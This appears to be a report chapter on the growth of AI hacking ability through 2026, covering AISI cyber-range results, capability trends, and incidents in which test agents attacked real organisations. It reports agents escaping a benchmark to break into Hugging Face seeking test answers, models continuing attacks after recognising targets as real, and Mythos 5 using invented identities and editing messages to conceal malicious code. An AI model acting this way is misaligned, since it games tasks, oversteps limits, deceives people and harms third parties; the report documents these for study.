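Human skill still mattered for some work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a test in which a system found all nine flaws with a harness that took months to design, and none when it worked autonomously. But the paper adds that once someone publishes a good harness, others can use it without repeating that work.

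Spending more also doesn't help if a model has no chance of success. Irregular therefore proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget this cost is very high, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already made a mistake they can't recover from. An attacker would want the budget with the lowest cost per success.

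A rough version of this calculation is possible for The Last Ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would put 100 million tokens at about $425. The first version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten runs, so each success would cost about $1,400. The later version succeeded in six of ten, which would lower the figure to about $700. Twenty hours of a professional's time would cost $1,200 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used in the ARTEMIS study. By this estimate, the first version cost more than a professional who always succeeded, and the later version cost less. The actual costs may have been lower, because a successful run need not use its whole token budget.

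XBOW tested Mythos Preview, the most capable model, on finding flaws and concluded that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

### The first complete runs

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, but the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged across all its attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from the three complete runs, while many of the others ended in roughly the same part of the attack as Opus 4.6's.

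Mythos did not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI warned against concluding from this that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems.

On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts, so Mythos's success was not a fluke limited to one company. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, AISI suggested that offensive skill might be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, companies that only want better programming assistants will also keep producing models that are better at hacking.

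In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to complete both ranges. AISI noted that large jumps in ability do not always come with a new model release. In the same post, AISI reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, one more than in April, but did not explain the change.

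The table converts these results into a success rate per step, assuming that the steps are equally hard and independent, with no retries. If the probability of completing all *n* steps is *q*, each step succeeds with probability *q* to the power 1/*n*. For Mythos's first result, that is 0.3 to the power 1/32, or about 96%.

| Model and range | Complete runs | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
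| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (April) | 2 of 10 | 95.1% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (April) | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Later Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (May) | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Later Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower (May) | 3 of 10 | 84.2% |

Doubling the completion rate from 30% to 60% took an improvement of only about two percentage points per step, so complete attacks can go from impossible to common while the model's skill at each step hardly seems to change. The last row also shows why completing Cooling Tower's seven steps was no easier than completing the 32 in The Last Ones. The later Mythos completed Cooling Tower at the same rate as its predecessor completed The Last Ones, so its chance of failing at each step must have been much higher.

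The assumptions do not fit the results perfectly. If every step of The Last Ones had a 96.3% chance of success, runs would average about 18 steps, but Mythos averaged 22. Its failures must have come later in the attack than the simple model predicts, which makes sense if the last ten steps are the longest. Opus 4.6 fits the same pattern: it averaged 16 steps, which implies that it would finish about one run in five, but it finished none. With only ten runs, that could be chance.

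Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would still occur by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the later version had improved.

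AISI concluded in April that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. It later built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has no planted route to a successful attack.

### A second test, with many dead ends

The Last Ones has a planned path from start to finish, and AISI keeps the range private. In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an open alternative that others can run. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on two separate parts of an attack.

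The first part covers breaking into websites. It contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and the system receives only the address of each application. The second part covers what happens after an attacker reaches a company's network. It has eight networks with 156 machines, of which 43 belong to an attack chain and the other 113 are decoys. Some networks also have antivirus software, machines that restart periodically, or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

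GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best in both parts. The table gives its average success rate over three attempts.

| Information supplied | Breaking into websites | Spreading through networks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting address | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Detailed hints about the weaknesses | 33.0% | 46.3% |

The 31.7% is the share of separate tasks that the system completed across eight networks, whereas the 20% or 30% for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones is the share of runs in which it finished the whole attack. The best systems took over almost everything on some networks but never got past the entry point on others.

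Claude Opus 4.7 came second at spreading through networks, with 15%. That figure leaves out 12 attempts that it stopped for safety reasons.

Liu and colleagues found that the systems wasted much of their effort on machines with no weakness. An experienced tester would choose targets based on which services each machine runs and what it probably stores. The systems were poor at this skill, which CTFs hardly test.

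They also failed to use the access they had gained. In one case, the intended route began with breaking into the company's internal wiki. The wiki held login details that led to the developers' source code, which contained a flaw in another program. The systems broke into the wiki but did not search it properly for passwords, so they never found the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, a system built for security testing, also failed in this case. An intruder who made the same mistake at Tarnbrook Valves would take over the employee's computer but overlook the technician's login.

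Results also varied a lot between attempts. In one attempt on a network, GPT-5.5 tried to break into a server with a standard hacking tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit for the same server and got in. It evidently had the skill both times but did not always use it. When the researchers counted a network task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 43.9%.

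GPT-5.5 stayed below 50% even with the detailed hints. Several systems improved little when given only a map of the network, because they still had to move between sections and combine the steps. On websites, by contrast, the systems gained most when the researchers told them which pages had flaws. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions deep in an application and 11% of those six deep.

Liu and colleagues concluded that current systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". But they set tighter limits than AISI did, stopping each network attempt after 500 steps or two hours. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens on average, not far above the minimum for completing The Last Ones. They acknowledged that a larger budget might have raised the scores, and they did not test Mythos Preview. Their test provides evidence that models which could complete a planned attack chain still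 had trouble finding the chain among many machines that were not part of it.

### How fast the time horizon grew

Completed attacks were too rare before April 2026 to show a rate of progress, so researchers used time horizons instead. To calculate one, they estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set, run a model on all of them, and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests, meaning it would succeed in about four of five attempts at similar tasks of that length.

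METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software engineering. An early application to hacking, from June 2025, found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of the time and a doubling time of about five months. *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) looks back on that application.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

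Other studies found rates in the same region.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 | 4.3-fold |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 | 7.2-fold |

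Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm also found a longer doubling time of 9.8 months when measuring from 2019.

The two studies' agreement on the growth rate is more impressive than any of their horizons. Lyptus found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours, while the other study's figure for June 2025 was six minutes. The gap is probably this large because the studies used different tasks and conditions, so a horizon from one cannot serve as the starting point for the other. Combining them would imply thirtyfold growth in about eight months, much faster than either study's own trend.

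AISI's own trend did not depend on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The token budget had a much larger effect. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the horizon of one recent model went from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and that of the best models went from roughly two hours to 14. (The longest task in the set took 12 hours, so the last figure is partly an extrapolation.)

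Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the larger budget made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. A doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget would become a doubling about every three months at the larger one. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the tester's token budget. Averages also hide the fact that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

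### Hours on single tasks and steps in a chain

The time-horizon curve covers only AISI's narrow tasks, in which a model looks for and exploits weaknesses in a self-contained system. A model can have a long horizon without ever having to use a password from one machine on another. AISI left its ranges out of the horizon estimates because it had only two. The measures of progress on the whole chain are the number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end.

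On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens rose almost sixfold in 18 months, from 1.7 to 9.8. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 14-fold in the same time. The two scales are too different to conclude from this that models learned single tasks more than twice as fast as whole attacks. The number of steps cannot exceed 32, while a horizon has no upper limit. The steps also get longer towards the end, so going from step 20 to step 25 is probably more progress than going from step 2 to step 7.

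The number of completed runs rose more abruptly. It stayed at zero for 18 months while horizons and average steps both increased. Within about two months of Opus 4.6, the average at 100 million tokens rose from 16 steps to 22, and complete runs went from none to three in ten.

The horizon curve would have given little warning of this. Someone who took the recent model's 40-minute horizon and assumed a doubling every 4.7 months would have expected a 20-hour horizon in about 23 months. Starting from the same model's four-hour horizon at the larger budget, they would have expected it in 11 months. A 20-hour horizon at 80% reliability is a stricter standard than finishing a 20-hour attack in three runs out of ten, so that result would not have strictly disproved the forecast. But an attacker who can retry does not need 80% reliability, so a forecast based on it can make a first success seem further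 away than it is.

By mid-2026, results on narrow tasks and complete attacks were much closer. With 50 million tokens, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 14 hours on narrow tasks. With 100 million, the later Mythos finished a 20-hour attack in 60% of its runs. The somewhat lower success rate fits the somewhat longer task, so joining the steps together no longer seemed to add much difficulty on a weakly protected network with a planned route. The Fudan results suggest that it still added difficulty when the route was hard to find.

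### How far behind were the open-weight models?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor the users of their models and ban attackers, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Nobody can do this to people who run a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines, and those people can also remove the model's safeguards. Defenders can therefore use the time between a skill's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one to prepare.

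AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 at first on The Last Ones but stalled at step 11. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on narrow tasks and did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. The open models were therefore further behind on complete attacks than on individual skills, although AISI considers the evidence from its few ranges weaker.

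The open models were much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the $85 spent on one run with Opus 4.6 would buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For an attacker with many easy targets, this difference could matter more than a few months' lag. But repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

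The first complete run by a model intended for open release came soon afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together, and CAISI (2026) published the results. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

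The lag was thus a little over three months when measured by first completion, but this measure makes Kimi K3 look closer to the best models than it was. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Two of those models had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten, and could easily have failed in all ten.

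Kimi K3's complete run is more surprising given its results on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It did not get its own code to run for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so for 20 on average. It therefore completed an intrusion, though only on a weakly protected network, without being able to do one of the hardest separate hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar mixture. Kimi K3 solved none of the company's hardest challenges, but it kept track of an attack across several systems and recovered from failed approaches much better than GLM-5.2 had. In 2025 tests, models had usually had the separate skills but lacked this persistence.

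## Summer 2026: test agents that broke into real systems

Completing one of AISI's ranges doesn't show that a model could do the same to a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did so when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test. No one intended the break-in, chose the target or approved any of the steps. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that models had also attacked real organisations during their tests.

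### From a benchmark to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many copies of the models ran at once, each as an agent with its own task. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

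On 8 July, agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. Two days later, one agent found the login details of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

On Saturday 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information when they processed it. Later that day, agents began running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

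According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, investigators recovered 17,613 separate actions over about four and a half days, an average of almost three a minute. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. (Some early accounts gave the shorter figure for the whole campaign, and Hugging Face later corrected its wording.)

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its data. OpenAI did not suspect its own agents until 20 July, when staff investigating other suspicious activity found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed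 its agents' involvement on 21 July.

### The stages the agents completed

The agents went through every stage of the attack chain.

| Stage | What the agents did at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Worked out that the company might hold the answers, and collected exposed login details |
| Initial access | Uploaded a malicious dataset that let them run commands on the company's servers |
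| Keeping the foothold | Set up a channel for sending further commands, and ran code in 41 of the processes that handle datasets |
| Privilege escalation | Took full control of at least one machine |
| Credential theft | Collected credentials for cloud services, the private network, code storage and internal messaging |
| Lateral movement | Reached several internal clusters |
| Objective | Downloaded private test material and four private code repositories |

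Some of this was easy, since anyone could have found the exposed login details. Other parts required strong component skills, including finding zero-days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner data. OpenAI's later report shows that the agents had taken some users' private material, including a 731-megabyte file from one account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

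Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its published software packages were clean. This mattered to many more people than the theft did, because a malicious change to a popular model or package could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. The agents altered one private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but that change never reached a released version.

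The agents were being tested on one component skill, writing exploits. Agents that could not produce the required exploit carried out an end-to-end intrusion into a company to look for the answer. No model had ever solved some of ExploitGym's tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In 2025, models could often write an exploit but could not complete an intrusion.

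### What replaced the human operator

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had built the harness that recorded Claude's discoveries and passed them on. OpenAI's agents improvised a substitute by leaving one another notes on an internal service. Over time this became a message board where they shared credentials, tools and results, and they developed rules for sorting messages and settling conflicts between agents. When one agent found a login it could not use, another could pick it up later. Incalmo's makers had designed a database to do a similar job.

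OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. It had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and in rare cases they also learned to use unofficial channels, which sometimes earned them a reward. The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. A larger token budget had helped models get further through AISI's ranges, and here it also gave the agents more time to look for ways around the test.

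Most of the agents' actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Hugging Face's account. These failures set the agents back little because they could quickly switch to another approach. A human intruder would rarely have the patience for this, and at a company with strict monitoring, the failed attempts might have ended the attack.

The research model carried out the main chain, from the first uploads to the internal clusters. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the exploits and took control of a different process, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get wider access. Sol was the only one of the two models that OpenAI's customers could use, so the intrusion is better evidence of what unreleased models could do that July than of what publicly available ones could do.

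This evidence is much better than that for GTG-1002, for which outsiders had to rely on Anthropic. Before it knew which company's models were involved, Hugging Face concluded from its own logs that an autonomous system had run the intrusion from start to finish. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) also includes examples of the commands. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, and asked METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently.

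### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorted through its security alerts, several of which together pointed to a break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyse the attack log in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's, so they ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines.

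The agents gained most of their access between Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. The company's defenders stopped the attack, but by then the agents had been inside for more than two days.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, traffic from the agents crashed an internal service, and investigators found that the agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging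 Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals.

The agents were conspicuous at both companies, but the defenders either misjudged the signs or reacted too late, so the agents' success did not depend on skilful evasion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. It also reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI company had identified.

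### Claude and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems while working on CTFs. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected.

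In the case with the most serious effects, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. Over four runs, it took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run, the model eventually identified the system as real but carried on.

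Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry, expecting an invented company to install it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it wrongly decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages automatically, and the package sent back some of that company's credentials. Despite its mistake about the internet, Mythos was able to use these credentials to get further into the company's systems.

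An unreleased Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better in such cases, but three uncontrolled incidents are very weak evidence of a trend.

Claude used basic methods against the three organisations, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic reached two of the victims before it published its findings, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

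In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It dates the case to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The full search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in AISI's published tests, so a model can get into a real organisation's systems without being able to complete a simulated attack.

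### One contractor, several companies

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and wrote that it had also changed the company's internal systems.

OpenAI had a second case of its own at Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), the name of an invented target again matched a real website, and an OpenAI model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw in the site. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human oversight. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that an Irregular spokesperson said the Meta case had the same cause as those already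 disclosed.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* also names Google among the companies whose models reached real systems. Irregular lists Google as a customer, but that does not show that the same error caused Google's case.

One contractor's mistakes gave models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI access to the internet, so the incidents were less independent than the number of companies involved makes them look. They still show that several companies' models would attack a real system if they mistook it for part of a test, and that the models could often get in.

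### AISI's own incident

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such an action, compared with one of the 35 with Sol (3%). The difference may be smaller than it looks, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and some later agents reused accounts and files left by earlier ones.

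In the most serious case, Mythos tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

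This was partly because AISI had set up some runs incorrectly, and the models concluded that they could not solve the task by the intended route. However, Mythos sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating these incidents as the same. OpenAI's agents had escaped, Irregular's tests had gone online by mistake, and AISI had allowed access deliberately. In all three cases, he told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*, nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI's monitoring tools did raise alarms, so its failure was more in how people responded.

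### Which part of the 2025 contrast fell

The operators of GTG-1002 had made four to six important decisions in each attack. At Hugging Face, the agents made all of them. They picked the target, tested the credentials, decided when to go deeper and chose what to take. By July 2026, AI models no longer needed a person to connect the stages of an intrusion into a real company.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not show that test agents can break into real systems reliably. It was a single success that took many agents, some of them using far more computing effort than OpenAI offers its customers. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 measures how rarely Claude ended up in a real network during a test. It is not a success rate, because most of the other runs never attacked a real network.

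The targets also differed greatly in difficulty. OpenAI describes Hugging Face's systems as hardened, and they were harder to break into than a website with a weak password. But Hugging Face has to process files from strangers, which gives an attacker an opening that Tarnbrook Valves would not. At the other extreme, some victims noticed nothing, which makes the undefended network in The Last Ones look less artificial. Such a network is a fairly good model of many smaller organisations, though not of a bank.

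None of the agents chose a victim for profit or espionage. This makes the smaller cases less alarming, because the models could attack whichever system was badly protected. It matters less in the Hugging Face case, where the agents sought something specific from one company and kept going until they got it. Unlike a deliberate attacker, the agents also had no reason to prepare in advance or hide from the victim.

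OpenAI found in early experiments that its usual instructions and harness could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. This makes a similar accident less likely among ordinary users, but it does not reduce the models' ability to carry out an intrusion for someone who wants one and gets past the safeguards.

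## May to November 2026: criminals and state groups use automated intrusion systems

By the time OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, criminals and spies were already using AI agents to attack organisations deliberately. The evidence about these attacks is patchier than the test results. Much of it comes from companies that sell protection against them, and some is available only because attackers left their servers open to the internet. Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented.

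### May: an unknown flaw that still needed a password

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals working together had planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google found the exploit, alerted the maker of the affected software, and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, partly because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are stronger evidence that a model helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw.

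Google's second reason was the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Conventional tools tend to miss such contradictions because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models can often infer what a developer meant the code to do.

The exploit required a valid username and password. AI had helped the criminals with one difficult part of the attack, but they still had to supply the rest.

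In the same report, Google said a suspected Chinese group had used two ready-made agent systems, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike chose among scanning tools and kept its findings in a separate memory, much as Incalmo kept a database of discovered machines. Strix looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Both systems automated the early part of an attack, and Google did not report that either had completed an intrusion.

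Another group had already used an AI agent in complete intrusions. Trend Micro found that a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The agent supported the attackers from initial access to lateral movement, and in some cases they stole the data they wanted. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, AI took part throughout the attack but people directed it.

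### July: four days in Taiwan

In August the Israeli company Dream published research on a breach of an Asian government, and Taiwan confirmed that hackers had attacked its agencies in July. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the attack started from a single government portal and came in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July. The attackers' AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also got into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*.

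The attackers had built their system from publicly available agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the system discarded seven supposed findings, including a suspected database flaw, after its agents rechecked them. Between waves, it looked for new techniques suited to the software the government used. It estimated a 99% chance of success for its most successful route, from a cracked login into internal systems, before trying it. The route then worked for 98.8% of accounts, which would fit 84 of the 85.

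One good estimate does not show that the system could generally predict its own chances of success. But the system seems to have accepted false results and repeated failed ideas much less than models in the 2025 tests, which often did both.

People disagreed about how much of the attack was automated. Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described "a hybrid approach in which hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents". Both views appear in ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).

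Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep also warned against exaggeration. He told Reuters that a capable operator had still chosen the victim and set the objective (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). That is true, but an attack can be autonomous even if a person gives the first instruction, as AISI does on its ranges. The ministry's description is a stronger objection because it suggests that people also did some of the hacking.

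The ministry said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry also said the attack came from overseas but did not blame a particular country. Outside experts suspected Chinese hackers.

### September: six hours to plan, build and launch

In its next report, on 8 September, Google described a criminal who had used AI agents to steal login details on a large scale. The break-in took place between April and June, as CyberInsider notes, so it probably came before the attack on Taiwan.

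The criminal first took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run the agents. ITPro reports that an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions were enough to plan, build and launch the campaign in under six hours. In that time the agents compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

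The main change from 2025 is how quickly the system was built. Jacob Klein of Anthropic called building the harness the hardest part of the GTG-1002 operation, and skilled people did that work. Here a chatbot did much of the equivalent work within hours. The six hours do not include the time spent writing the instructions, which already existed, but an attacker can reuse such instructions with almost no effort.

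The task was also easier than most espionage. An attacker who stole passwords from Tarnbrook Valves would still have to use them to reach the design files. This criminal wanted the passwords themselves and could collect them from any organisation that had left them exposed, so the agents did not have to find their way through a particular victim's network.

Google said in the September report that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, although Dream had published its account of the July attack less than a month earlier. Google may have had no evidence of its own about that attack, or it may have used a stricter definition of autonomy. Several later claims that an attack was "the first" depend on what the speaker counts as autonomous.

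### October and November: ARTEX and other free frameworks

Attackers could soon skip most of the work of building an intrusion system by using agentic offensive frameworks. These are ready-made programs that let AI models run penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) or real attacks with little supervision. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their own security and others later adapted for attacks, according to Faisal (2026) in *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports*.

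By 30 October, enough attackers were using such software that Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, published advice for defenders, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). On 13 November, the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX.

A framework needs a model to run it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial models. By then, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only a few months.

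An attacker can use a framework without automating the whole attack. Google found a framework called CAIRN in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation. Another attacker used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for flaws between late August and early October. In both cases the software automated individual steps, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

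Agents also let individuals work on a scale that used to require a team. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who ran 66 operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. VULONE found the evidence on a server the operator had left exposed. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes another lone operator, who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. These numbers measure activity better than success, since an attacker can target an organisation, or reach one of its systems, without achieving their goal.

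### The attack on the European Commission

The best-known European case began on 22 October, when the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack. The attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed it on 19 November and called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never reported an attack with an AI tool until then.

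Regnier did not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified it as ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The attribution is plausible because CERT-EU was in a position to know, but the Commission did not confirm it.

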